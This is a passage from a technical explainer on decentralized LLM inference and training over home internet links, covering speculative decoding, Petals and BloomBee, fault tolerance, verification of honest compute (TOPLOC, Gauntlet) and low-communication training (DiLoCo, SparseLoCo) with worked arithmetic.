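The six-machine chain from the last section sends 16 KB per token, with a delay of 33 ms and 15 ms of computing per stage. Suppose that the draft model takes 80 ms to guess eight tokens, that each pass through the chain yields three, and that the GPUs can check eight tokens as quickly as they compute one. Speculation then speeds up a single conversation if the bandwidth is above 8 Mb/s. An average American home connection is well above that, and would let the chain go from 3.3 to about 6.3 tokens per second, leaving out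 the trip back to the client. For a batch of 32 conversations, the threshold is 32 times as high, about 250 Mb/s, so speculation over the same connection would slow the chain down.

Chen and colleagues measured the same effect. They reduced the extra data with a small classifier that runs on the first machine and drops unlikely guesses before they are sent on. It cut the data by 60% and kept 96% of the accepted tokens. Even so, with 32 conversations, speculation raised the output by 12.5% at 45 Gb/s and by 1% at 500 Mb/s, and lowered it by 21% at 250 Mb/s. BloomBee therefore turns speculation off on slower connections.

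Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, propose a similar method, Decentralized Speculative Decoding. They calculate that it saves

(N − 1) · t₁ · (k − 1) ÷ k

of network time per token, where N is now the number of machines, t₁ the delay of one link and k the average number of tokens accepted per round. For six machines, a delay of 33 ms and three accepted tokens, that is 110 ms per token. The formula leaves out the time to draft the guesses and to transmit the larger payload.

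Song and colleagues' method ran up to 2.59 times as fast as ordinary decoding, but their experiments are weak evidence of its speed over the internet. They spread models with 8 billion parameters over four to eight data-centre GPUs with 100 Gb/s links, although any one of these GPUs could have held the whole model. They only simulated the effect of adding machines, and the simulation showed 37% less communication at eight nodes than with standard speculative decoding. Most of the speedup comes from speculation itself. On a set of programming problems, an existing method for data centres reached 2.31 times the ordinary speed and theirs reached 2.56. Part of the remaining gain comes from a looser check on tokens that seem unimportant, such as punctuation, so the output may differ from what the large model would have written.

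### What BloomBee achieved

BloomBee also chooses which machines to use. For each possible batch size, its planner finds the fastest way to divide the layers among the machines in the chain, and it may give a machine no layers if its connection or GPU would slow the others down. This takes under a millisecond for eight machines and 80 layers.

The planner can also move the KV cache from a GPU into the computer's main memory, which leaves room for more layers on each machine, so the chain needs fewer machines. At 20 Mb/s, two GPUs with their caches in main memory produced 22% more than three GPUs without this change, because the data made fewer trips. On faster connections, the two GPUs produced less in total than the three, but more per dollar.

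Reducing network time could save a lot. In the test across three American states, which ran on Petals, the network took 57% of the time, while moving data around inside each machine took only 3 ms per step. Chen and colleagues then compared BloomBee with Petals and another system, Helix, at several bandwidths simulated on a local network. At the lowest, 20 Mb/s, BloomBee reached 67 tokens per second with the 30-billion-parameter model, 1.76 times as fast as Petals. That total was spread over 32 conversations, so each received about two tokens per second.

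Chen and colleagues say only that they limited the bandwidth in this emulation, but their timings suggest that there was also a network delay. At 20 Mb/s, transfers for four models, with payloads from 256 to 512 KB, each took between 99 and 107 ms longer than the data alone would need. A fixed delay would add about the same time to every message, whatever its size, and the same transfers took only 4 to 8 ms in total on the 45 Gb/s network. The figure of 67 tokens per second therefore probably includes a realistic internet delay of about 100 ms. The timings at other bandwidths are less clear. At 500 Mb/s, a transfer for the 30-billion-parameter model took 7 ms, which is too short to include any delay, while transfers for the other three models took 33 to 38 ms.

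Chen and colleagues also ran a test over the real internet, with an A100 in California and gaming GPUs in New Jersey and Canada. BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second for 32 conversations, compared with 89 for Petals and 66 for Helix. The machines' connections ran at 280 to 643 Mb/s, five to eleven times the average American upload speed, so BloomBee had less transmission time to save and its lead over Petals was only 21%.

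### Why more machines may add nothing

It would seem natural to raise the output by adding machines. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), from a company that builds software for running and training models on scattered computers, argues that this often fails. While it generates text, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory once per step, whether it is serving one conversation or ten. Extra conversations are therefore almost free, as on the Petals servers in the last section, until their KV caches fill the memory. An H100 would have to serve about 295 conversations at once before arithmetic became the limit. With Llama 2 13B at 16 bits and conversations of 4,096 tokens, it has room for 15. The total output is then simply

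tokens per second = conversations that fit in memory ÷ time for one pass through the chain

If the number of machines doubles, each holds half as many layers, and the chain has room for twice as many conversations. But each pass also has twice as many hops. Where network delay makes up most of the time, the pass takes twice as long and total output stays the same. The GPUs can't fill their idle time with other conversations, because every conversation occupies cache space on every machine, even while its activations are elsewhere.

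Prime Intellect derives a rule of thumb from this. If a model fits on one machine, spreading it over a long chain of machines raises the output only if one step on the single machine takes longer than the delay of one hop. A step often takes less than 20 ms, and a hop across a continent can take 100 ms. The limit is stricter for a single conversation. With two machines 100 ms apart, even infinitely fast GPUs couldn't produce more than 5 tokens per second, whereas one H100 could in theory produce 121 with Llama 2 13B.

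By the same reasoning, micro-batching doesn't help, because the GPU takes as long to process a quarter of the conversations as all of them. Prime Intellect assumes that the data is small enough that transmission time doesn't matter. BloomBee's results seem to contradict its conclusion, but BloomBee gained most at 20 Mb/s, where sending a batch took much longer than computing it.

The argument is weaker for a model that barely fits. Its weights take up most of the memory of a short chain, so the first extra machines increase the room for conversations by a much larger factor than they increase the delay. The table shows this for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (35 GB) on machines with 24 GB each and conversations of 4,000 tokens (1.3 GB each). The only delay it counts is 100 ms per hop.

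| Machines in the chain | Room for caches | Conversations | Tokens per second for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 GB | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | 61 GB | 46 | 2.5 | 115 |
| 8 | 157 GB | 119 | 1.25 | 149 |

Going from two machines to four more than doubles the output, but going from four to eight adds only 30% and halves the speed of every conversation. Splitting the eight machines into two separate chains of four would be better and would produce 230 tokens per second.

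Parallax, a system from the company Gradient, builds such separate chains automatically. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software plans in two phases. In the first, it places as many copies of the model as it can, each on as few machines as possible within a single region. It then shifts layers between the machines of a copy to give faster GPUs more of them. In the second phase, when a request arrives, the software picks the fastest route through the layers, using speeds and delays that the machines publish every one or two seconds. The route may combine parts of different copies.

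The shortest chains don't always give the highest total output. In the example above, four chains of two machines would produce 180 tokens per second, less than two chains of four, but each conversation would run twice as fast.

In tests with Qwen3 32B, Parallax averaged 1.58 times the output of HexGen, an earlier system, and reached up to 3.6 times. The tests ran on seven gaming GPUs in data centres, on average only 10 ms apart, although Tong and colleagues describe the machines as volunteer nodes. The delay between homes spread over a continent would be several times longer. The comparison also doesn't include Petals.

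### Total output and the speed of one conversation

Nearly all the wide-area methods raise the total output of a group of machines. Dividing by the 32 conversations in Chen and colleagues' batches shows what each user would have seen:

| Test with the 30-billion-parameter model | Total tokens per second | Per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Petals, emulated 20 Mb/s | 38 | 1.2 |
| BloomBee, emulated 20 Mb/s | 67 | 2.1 |
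| Petals, real internet | 89 | 2.8 |
| BloomBee, real internet | 108 | 3.4 |

A person with only one conversation would gain even less from some of these methods. Micro-batching doesn't help, because there is no second group of conversations to compute while the first one travels. Compression saves about 1 ms of the 50 ms that each stage takes in the six-machine example, because the activations for one token are small. Extra copies of the model serve more people but don't make any answer faster. Speculative decoding, however, roughly doubled the speed in the worked example, and it works best with few conversations, when the extra guesses add little data.

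Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for offline work, such as processing large collections of documents, where nobody is waiting for a particular answer. At 67 tokens per second, three gaming GPUs on 20 Mb/s connections would produce 5.8 million tokens a day. Someone chatting with the same system would receive about 90 words a minute, less than half most people's reading speed.

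## What happens when machines drop out, fail or cheat?

The speeds in the last two sections came from machines that stayed online and did their work correctly. People often switch home machines off, connections drop, and in an open network some participants may send false results. When a model is split by layers, one missing stage stops the whole chain.

### How often a chain breaks

In a chain of 20 stages, each on a home machine that stays online for eight hours at a time on average, 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 machines leave per hour, or one every 24 minutes. If each stage takes 50 ms, as in the earlier example, the chain takes a second per token and about eight minutes for a 500-token answer. If machines leave at random moments, the chain loses a machine before finishing 29% of such answers.

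The remedy is to keep several copies of every stage on different machines. Suppose each machine is online for a share a of the time, each stage has r copies, and the chain has N stages. All copies of one stage are offline at once with probability (1 − a)^r, so the share of time in which the network can form a full chain is

availability = (1 − (1 − a)^r)^N

For 20 stages and machines that are online half the time, this gives:

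| Copies of each stage | Machines in total | Time with a full chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 60 | 7% |
| 5 | 100 | 53% |
| 7 | 140 | 85% |
| 10 | 200 | 98% |

With 100 machines, about 50 are online at any moment. The model needs only 20, one for each stage, yet it is unavailable nearly half the time because some stage has no copy online. If machines were online 90% of the time, three copies of each stage (60 machines) would keep the model available 98% of the time. At the original 50% uptime, a model split into only six stages, with five copies of each (30 machines), would be available 83% of the time.

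The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if machines fail independently. Home machines don't, because their owners sleep at similar hours. Suppose all 200 machines are in one region and are online 90% of the time by day and 10% by night. The average is still 50%, but the chain is almost always complete by day and complete only about 0.02% of the time at night, so the true availability is 50% instead of 98%. Putting half of the copies on the other side of the world would raise availability above 99.9%, because one group would always be in its daytime. The formula also leaves out power cuts and failures at large internet providers, which can take many machines offline at once.

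The formula also assumes that each machine always holds the same stage. Petals needs fewer copies because its servers can switch layers. In Borzunov and colleagues' simulation, the 15 servers online at the quietest times had room for about 83 layers (5.5 each on average), barely more than one copy of BLOOM's 70. The chain still stayed complete throughout, because every server checked once a minute whether it should move to other layers. When only new arrivals chose their layers by this rule and the other servers never moved, throughput fell quickly whenever servers left.

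A server that moves to a new stage first has to download that stage's layers. Split into 20 stages, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 1.75 GB per stage. Downloading one stage takes 45 seconds at the average American download speed, but about four minutes if the only source is another home machine with an average upload speed.

### How Petals rescues a conversation

When a server drops out, a spare copy of its layers isn't enough to continue a conversation, because the server also held part of the conversation's KV cache. Restarting from the first token would rebuild the cache, but a long answer on unreliable machines might never finish. Working without caches avoids the problem but is very slow for long texts.

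Petals instead uses the copies of the activations that the client collects, which include the inputs of every stage since the start of the conversation. If a server fails, the client does the following:

1. It bans the failed server and looks for others that hold the missing layers.
2. It picks the fastest route through those layers, which may take two or more servers if no single one holds them all.
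3. It sends the stored inputs in one go. The replacement processes them like a prompt, which rebuilds the cache.
4. It continues with the next token. The other servers don't have to recompute anything.

With a 70-billion-parameter model and a conversation of 4,000 tokens, the client has to send 66 MB to the replacement, which takes 9 seconds at 57 Mb/s, or half that with 8-bit compression. In the chain that loses a stage every 24 minutes, this adds less than 1% to the total time. The client also has to store the inputs of all 20 stages, which take up about 1.3 GB at 16 bits.

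Borzunov and colleagues tested the method on a small version of BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters in four stages. They simulated failures by resetting stages at random, so that each transfer of activations failed with a fixed probability. The table gives the speeds for 1,024 tokens, in tokens per second:

| Transfers that fail | Restart after each failure | No caches | Petals' method |
|---|---|---|---|
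| none | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.01% | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1% | didn't finish in an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Restarting was fastest when nothing failed, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to their own code being less mature. At a 1% failure rate, restarting had no realistic chance of finishing, because it needed about 4,100 successful transfers in a row. Petals' method lost four fifths of its speed at that rate but still finished. For texts of only 128 tokens, working without caches was about as fast as Petals at a 1% failure rate.

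The 20-stage chain loses one machine about every 29,000 transfers, or 0.003%, which is well below the lowest failure rate in the test. By this measure, people switching off their machines would barely slow Petals down. However, brief connection failures would add to the rate, and recovery was unrealistically fast in the test because all four GPUs were in one computer with no limit on bandwidth, so resending the inputs took almost no time. Borzunov and colleagues also shut down random servers during inference and fine-tuning to check that the results stayed correct, but they don't report speeds for this.

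### Failures during training

During training, a machine may drop out between the forward and backward passes, taking with it the activations it had stored for the backward pass. SWARM, an earlier system for training on volunteers' machines, then sends the affected piece of data through the whole pipeline again. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) presents GWTF, a system that repeats only the missing part.

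In GWTF, each small piece of a batch (a microbatch) carries a list of the machines it has passed through. Suppose a microbatch went through machines A to F, and D crashes before the backward pass reaches it. C still has its own activations and sends them to a substitute that holds the same layers as D. The substitute repeats D's part of the forward pass and connects to E, which has already computed its gradient. The backward pass then continues from there.

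GWTF also plans routes. It estimates how long each hop takes, using much the same sum as for Petals' time per token, and machines in the same stage swap connections when that shortens the slowest hop. An elected leader assigns new machines to the busiest stage, starting with the highest-capacity ones.

Blagoev and colleagues compared GWTF with SWARM on 18 simulated machines in six stages. In every round of training, each machine had a fixed chance of crashing or coming back. The table shows the minutes needed per microbatch when the machines had different amounts of memory:

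| Chance of crashing or returning per round | SWARM | GWTF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 4.53 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 5.36 | 3.47 |

The largest saving, about 45%, came at 10% churn (machines joining and leaving). The averages are uncertain because individual rounds varied so much. SWARM's average of 4.53 minutes, for example, had a standard deviation of 4.08 minutes. When the machines were identical and none crashed, GWTF was slightly slower than SWARM. Churn of 10% doubled GWTF's time per microbatch, and churn of 20% tripled it.

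This was far more churn than in the example with eight-hour sessions. At the 10% setting, a GWTF round took about five minutes, so a machine would have stayed for less than an hour on average. With eight-hour sessions, a machine would have about a 1% chance of leaving in any one round.

The test also differs from real training over the internet. Five workstation GPUs simulated all the machines in their ten locations, with artificial delays and bandwidths of 50 to 500 Mb/s. The model had only 16 small layers, so Blagoev and colleagues cut the bandwidth by a factor of 32 to imitate the traffic of a larger one. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 10% crash rate, the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training.

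GWTF assumes that every stage always has at least one live machine. Training depends on this more than inference does. If every machine running a stage drops out during inference, another can download the same weights, because they never change. In training, the latest weights exist only on the machines running that stage, so the run would have to return to its last checkpoint. Blagoev and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out how to save checkpoints efficiently when the machines storing them may also crash.

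### Reaching machines behind home routers

Even a machine that is online can be hard to reach. A home router shares one public address among all the devices in the house. When one of them opens a connection to the outside, the router records it and passes the replies back. It usually drops a message that arrives without such a request, because it has no record of which device the message is for. Two home PCs therefore can't simply connect to each other. Firewalls in offices and universities block incoming connections on purpose.

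*Lattica* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes networking software that deals with this, made by Gradient, the company behind Parallax. A third machine with a public address gives each PC the other's address, and both PCs open a connection to each other at the same time, so that each router treats the other side's messages as replies. If this fails, the third machine relays all the traffic between them.

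In tests with various kinds of routers, about 70% of attempts led to a direct connection. On average, six hops in a 20-stage chain would therefore need a relay. If each relay adds 33 ms of delay, the six would add 0.2 seconds to the roughly one second each token already takes. The client could avoid some relays if it had several copies of each stage to choose from. Relays need little bandwidth for single tokens, but long prompts and training updates would put a heavy load on them. The four servers behind firewalls in Petals' real-world test used such relays.

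Yang and colleagues call their tests preliminary and don't say how many connections they tried. They measured speeds on machines with 10 Gb/s networks, so the results are a poor guide to home connections. Between continents, the software handled 110 messages per second of 256 KB each, or about 225 Mb/s, compared with 850 messages per second within a single computer.

### When a machine returns wrong results

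Wrong activations from a faulty or dishonest server are harder to detect than a crash, because the later layers process them as usual and the chain still produces text. If 5% of servers returned wrong activations, 64% of 20-stage chains would contain at least one such server. Once the network pays for work, participants have a motive to cheat, because returning made-up numbers uses less electricity than computing real ones.

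Borzunov and colleagues proposed two defences for Petals. Special peers could send servers test requests that look like ordinary ones and ban those that answer wrongly. A client could also run the same text through two chains that share no servers and compare the results, which would use twice the resources. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because different GPUs round numbers differently even when they work correctly.

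### Scoring training updates

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join the run through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in digital tokens. In every round, each participant trained their own full copy of the model on some text and sent a compressed update to the others. A checking system called Gauntlet decided which updates counted and how much each participant earned.

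Gauntlet's main test is to try the update out. A validator, a machine that holds the current model, calculates

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the participant's update, β for a small step size and D for a random sample of training text. L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on that text. A positive score means that the update improved the model. It doesn't matter how the participant produced the update, so people can use more data or better settings than the standard program and earn more.

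The scores vary from round to round, so the validator ranks participants only against others tested in the same round and combines these rankings into a long-term rating, much like a chess rating. In simulations, a participant who trained on twice as much text reliably rated above the others, and the rating of one whose copy of the model was three steps out of date fell quickly.

A participant could also copy somebody else's good update. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text for every round and compares how much the update helps the model on that text and on random text. An update trained on the assigned text should help more on that text, while a copied update should on average help equally on both. Gauntlet also runs checks that take less compute on many more participants each round, testing whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether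 a few of the participant's weights match the validator's. Each failed check cuts part of the participant's score by a quarter.

The tests need a trusted machine with the whole model and some extra computation. The validators could test only five participants per round, so a bad update could enter the average before anyone had tested its sender. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and limit the damage by averaging only the updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants, scaled so that none can dominate. They also warn that some malicious behaviour may escape the tests. For example, an update could lower the loss on ordinary text and still teach the model a harmful response to some rare phrase.

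After 20,000 rounds, the model scored about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens of text. The participants used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that also used Gauntlet. That run kept a few more participants active than it needed, so that spare ones could replace any that dropped out.

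Both runs avoided the router problem by exchanging updates through cloud storage. Each participant uploaded its update to its own storage space and the others downloaded it from there, so no home machine had to accept an incoming connection. But the runs depended on the storage company staying online. The method suits training because the exchanges are infrequent, but in a chain of machines generating text, it would add an upload and a download to every hop for every token.

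### Checking that inference was honest

A participant running inference could cheat by using a smaller model than promised or storing numbers with fewer bits to save money, or by secretly adding instructions to the prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), developed at Prime Intellect, checks for such cheating. The provider records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the last layer after every 32 tokens it generates, and encodes them as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes. Storing all of that layer's activations for the same tokens would take 262 KB with an 8-billion-parameter model.

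The checker then runs the same model on the finished text and compares its own largest activations with the record. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens in one pass, like a prompt. The method uses the largest values because rounding differences between GPUs mostly affect the small ones.

In the tests, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size between honest results from different GPUs and software, below the rejection threshold of 38. When somebody had added a hidden instruction to the prompt, at least 67 values differed, even if the instruction was only a few words long. When somebody had used a different model, nearly all of them did. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments. For Llama 2 13B, recording took 0.26 ms per token and checking took 81 ms. An older method that uses cryptographic proofs would need about 23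 days to produce the proof for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

However, TOPLOC misses some kinds of cheating. A provider can write the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to produce a valid record. Small changes to the prompt and slight retraining of the model are also hard to detect. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones is hard to detect too, because the difference is close to normal rounding noise. This is a weakness for home machines, whose owners have a strong reason to use fewer bits. A malicious customer might find prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest provider fails the check.

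Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) introduced a second version that also works for models split across several machines. If the final output passes the check, the whole group gets paid. If it fails, the checker replays the records stage by stage to find the first faulty machine and cuts that machine's reward. The new version also checks how the provider picked each token. Because the random numbers are reproducible, the checker can estimate whether the large model would have picked the same tokens, which should catch the trick with the small model. The announcement gives no detection rates.

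Checking a random sample of the answers takes less computing than checking them all. If the checker tests one answer in ten, a machine that cheats every time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 answers uncaught. But the checker still has to run the complete model. For a trillion-parameter model, that requires either a server with half a terabyte of fast memory, which splitting the model was meant to make unnecessary, or a second chain of machines that the checker trusts.

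## How can a model be trained over home-speed connections?

Training is hard to spread over home connections because the copies of a model have to exchange so much data. Epoch AI calculated that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years. All of that is transfer time, so faster processors wouldn't shorten it.

Total traffic is the number of exchanges times the size of each message, so nodes can reduce it by exchanging updates less often or by sending less each time. Most current methods do both. Nodes too small to hold a full copy of the model have to split it between them, and then they need to reduce the traffic from activations.

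### DiLoCo step by step

Most training over the internet builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for groups of processors with poor connections between the groups. One round works as follows:

1. Every node starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own text for H steps, with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, a variant of Adam. It sends nothing during this time.
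3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is the pseudo-gradient, with one number for every parameter.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. Every node treats the average as a gradient and uses a second, "outer" optimizer to update the starting weights. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

The outer optimizer is gradient descent with Nesterov momentum:

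m ← β · m + Δ

θ ← θ − α · (Δ + β · m)

Here θ stands for the weights at the start of the round and Δ for the averaged pseudo-gradient. The momentum m is a running sum of earlier averages, β sets how much of it carries over each round, and α is the step size.

Suppose a weight is 1.00 at the start of a round and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Averaging the two copies would give 0.92. But if earlier rounds moved the weight in the same direction and left a momentum of 0.05, then with β = 0.9 and α = 0.8 the new weight is 0.846, which is lower than either node's value.

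DiLoCo's outer momentum matters a good deal. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight nodes, with 15 local steps per round. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 (lower is better), compared with 2.87 without the outer momentum and 2.69 for ordinary training, with an exchange after every step.

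With H = 500, the nodes exchange data 500 times less often. Douillard and colleagues report that eight nodes then did as well as ordinary training, while Epoch AI describes a small loss of quality. In the example with 671 billion parameters, 500 local steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, which is still far too long, so the messages also have to be smaller.

DiLoCo doesn't save memory. Each node stores everything that ordinary training needs, plus the weights from the start of the round and the outer momentum, although it can keep these two in main memory while the GPU trains.

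### Spreading the exchange over time

In DiLoCo, the connection is idle for H steps, then carries updates for the whole model at once while the GPUs wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times within the round. With 15 steps per round and three fragments, the nodes exchange one fragment every five steps. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Short delays make little difference to the model's quality.

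The total traffic stays the same, but the connection can be slower. Sarfi and colleagues tested the three-fragment version on a one-billion-parameter model with compressed updates. The largest single exchange fell from 35 to 12 MB, and the final loss was 2.51 either way. According to Epoch AI, combining streaming with 4-bit numbers takes about 100 times less bandwidth than exchanging full gradients after every batch.

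Overlapping the exchange with the computing also leaves room for a larger model. Epoch AI considers a run that computes for 38 minutes and then synchronizes for 7. By its scaling rules, a model n times as large takes n times as long to synchronize, while its computing phase shrinks by a factor of n^0.7 because the developer would also use more computing power. The exchange would therefore take as long as the computing once the model was about 2.7 times as large. If the computing phase stayed at 38 minutes, the model could grow about fivefold before reaching that point.

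### Nodes that run at different speeds

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all nodes to synchronize, so one slow or broken node delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed this requirement. Its system has "learners", groups of chips that each train a full copy of the model, and a central "syncer" that keeps the shared version. The syncer only adds and averages numbers, so it runs on ordinary CPUs.

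A learner never waits. It trains at its own speed and reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer collects that fragment from the learners that have reported, averages it, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. Learners that are offline or late simply miss that exchange. Each contribution counts with the weight

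weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

so a learner that processed more text since the last exchange counts for more, particularly if it did so in a few large steps.

How long the syncer should wait turned out to matter. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight learners with two kinds of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of random variation. The table gives average scores on text and image tests:

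| The syncer waits for | Share of chip time in use | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| the first learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| the first learner, plus a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

If the syncer acted on the first report, it usually averaged only one learner at a time, which made the model worse. Waiting up to one step let most of the other learners catch up, and no training time was lost because the learners kept training during the wait.

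Decoupled DiLoCo also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so a chip fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that shrinks and regrows around each failure. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same with both methods.

In another test, the number of learners rose and fell to imitate a day-night cycle, with four permanent learners and up to twelve extra ones. The total amount of computing was fixed. With the most extra learners, training took 62% of the time the four would have needed alone. The best possible figure was 50%, and ordinary training took 80%.

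These results are relevant to home machines, which also come and go and differ in speed, though by much more than 18%. But the team aimed mainly at surviving failures and ran the tests on Google's data-centre network, which is nothing like home connections. Every learner sent and received one of 24 fragments of the model at every step. For the model with 5 billion parameters, a fragment is about 208 million numbers, or 0.4 GB at 16 bits, which would take about a minute to upload at 57 Mb/s.

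### Sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, reduces the size of the messages. Most of the numbers in a pseudo-gradient are small, so each node sends only the largest ones and keeps the rest for later. For each node, one round of SparseLoCo computes

e ← β · e + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − s

and then all nodes update their weights with the average of the messages s:

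θ ← θ − α · average(s)

Δ is again the node's own pseudo-gradient after H local steps. The buffer e holds everything the node has not yet sent. Top-k picks the k values furthest from zero, and Q rounds them to a few bits.

In *top-k selection*, the software cuts each table of weights into 64-by-64 blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the largest values in each block. A node also has to tell the others the position of each value it picked, which takes only 12 bits within a block (2¹² = 4,096). In tests where nodes sent 3% of the values, sending the largest gave a lower loss (2.70) than sending values picked at random (2.98).

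*Quantization* reduces each selected value to 2 bits. The software divides the range of the values into four bins and sends each value's bin number, along with a small table of the average value in each bin. Using 2 bits had no measurable effect on the loss, but training failed with 1 bit, giving a loss of 4.79.

The buffer e is called *error feedback*, and it lets a node eventually send small, steady changes that it would otherwise never send. Suppose a weight should change by 0.3 in every round, but the message includes only changes above 0.8. With β = 0.95, the buffer for that weight grows from 0.3 to 0.585 and then 0.856, so the node sends the change in the third round.

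SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues added top-k selection to ordinary DiLoCo, quality dropped sharply, probably because the momentum kept amplifying the few large values selected. They argue that SparseLoCo's buffer serves the same purpose as momentum, since it also accumulates changes over several rounds. To test this, they gave each DiLoCo node its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo empties its buffer, and the loss stayed at 2.76.

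The table compares the methods for the model with 512 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight nodes. The last column is the message size times the number of exchanges.

| Method | One message | Exchanges | Loss | Sent by each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 | 2.8 GB |
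| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 | 0.9 GB |

By sending 3% of the values, SparseLoCo used 30 times less communication than DiLoCo and still trained a better model. In a timed test with a limit of about 300 Mb/s between nodes, it reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours earlier.

### How much a node has to send and receive

In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo for a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The nodes took 30 local steps per round and sent 64 values from each block of 4,096, or 1 in 64. A value takes 14 bits, 2 for the number and 12 for its position. One node's update is therefore

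72.7 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits = 15.9 billion bits, or 2.0 GB

The full pseudo-gradient would take 291 GB at 32 bits per number, 146 times as much as the 2 GB update. Most of the 2 GB consists of the positions of the numbers sent. In theory, 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would shrink the update to 1.3 GB. Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit slowed the run too much. Sarfi and colleagues, in the latest version of their paper, from July 2026, describe an encoding that comes within about 0.6 bits of the limit with negligible delay.

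Each node uploads its own 2 GB update once but downloads every other node's. On average, 16.9 nodes contributed to a round, so a node had to download about 34 GB. Lidin and colleagues report that no node exceeded 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, and that communication took 70 seconds per round, after 20 minutes of computing. These figures are inconsistent, because downloading 34 GB at 500 Mb/s takes 9 minutes. Even uploading one update at 110 Mb/s takes 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange.

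One possible explanation is that the speeds are really in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger. The downloads would then take 68 seconds and the upload 18, which matches the reported time well if they run at the same time. A second measurement also suggests megabytes. Lidin and colleagues report 12 seconds at the same speeds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 nodes. With the same compression, the downloads would take 49 seconds if the speeds were in megabits per second and 6 if they were in megabytes. However, both this paper and that of Sarfi and colleagues give the speeds in Mb/s.

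The other possibility is that nodes transfer data while they compute. Lidin and colleagues mention that nodes can upload at different times, but they count everything outside the computing phase as communication and describe no transfers during that phase. Neither paper settles the question, though megabytes fit the arithmetic better.

What the run shows about home connections depends heavily on whether the link speeds are in megabytes or megabits. If they are in megabytes, the nodes had links of up to 4 Gb/s, far faster than the average home connection. If they are in megabits, each round would take about 31 minutes instead of 21 without any overlap between computation and communication, and the GPUs would be busy 64% of the time instead of the reported 94.5%.

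An average American home connection would take 5 minutes to upload the update and 14 to download the others, almost as long as the 20 minutes of computing. It could just keep up if the transfers ran in the background. But each node also used eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100, to finish its share of the computing in that time.

The downloads also grow with the number of nodes. With 100 contributors, each node would download about 200 GB per round, which takes 1.4 hours at the average American download speed. A central server that adds up the updates would help less than expected, because nodes pick different positions, so the sum has many more non-zero values than any single update.

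For Epoch AI's 671-billion-parameter model, the same settings would cut upload time from thousands of years to about 220 days at 60 Mb/s. Downloading 17 updates per round at 310 Mb/s would take two years. A slightly better method or connection could make these times practical, but every node would still need to be able to hold and train a model of that size.

### When no node can hold the model

To train a large model, home PCs would have to form a chain, as in Petals, and send activations along it on the forward pass and the gradients of those activations back on the backward pass. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this with unreliable machines by routing work away from those that are slow or have failed.

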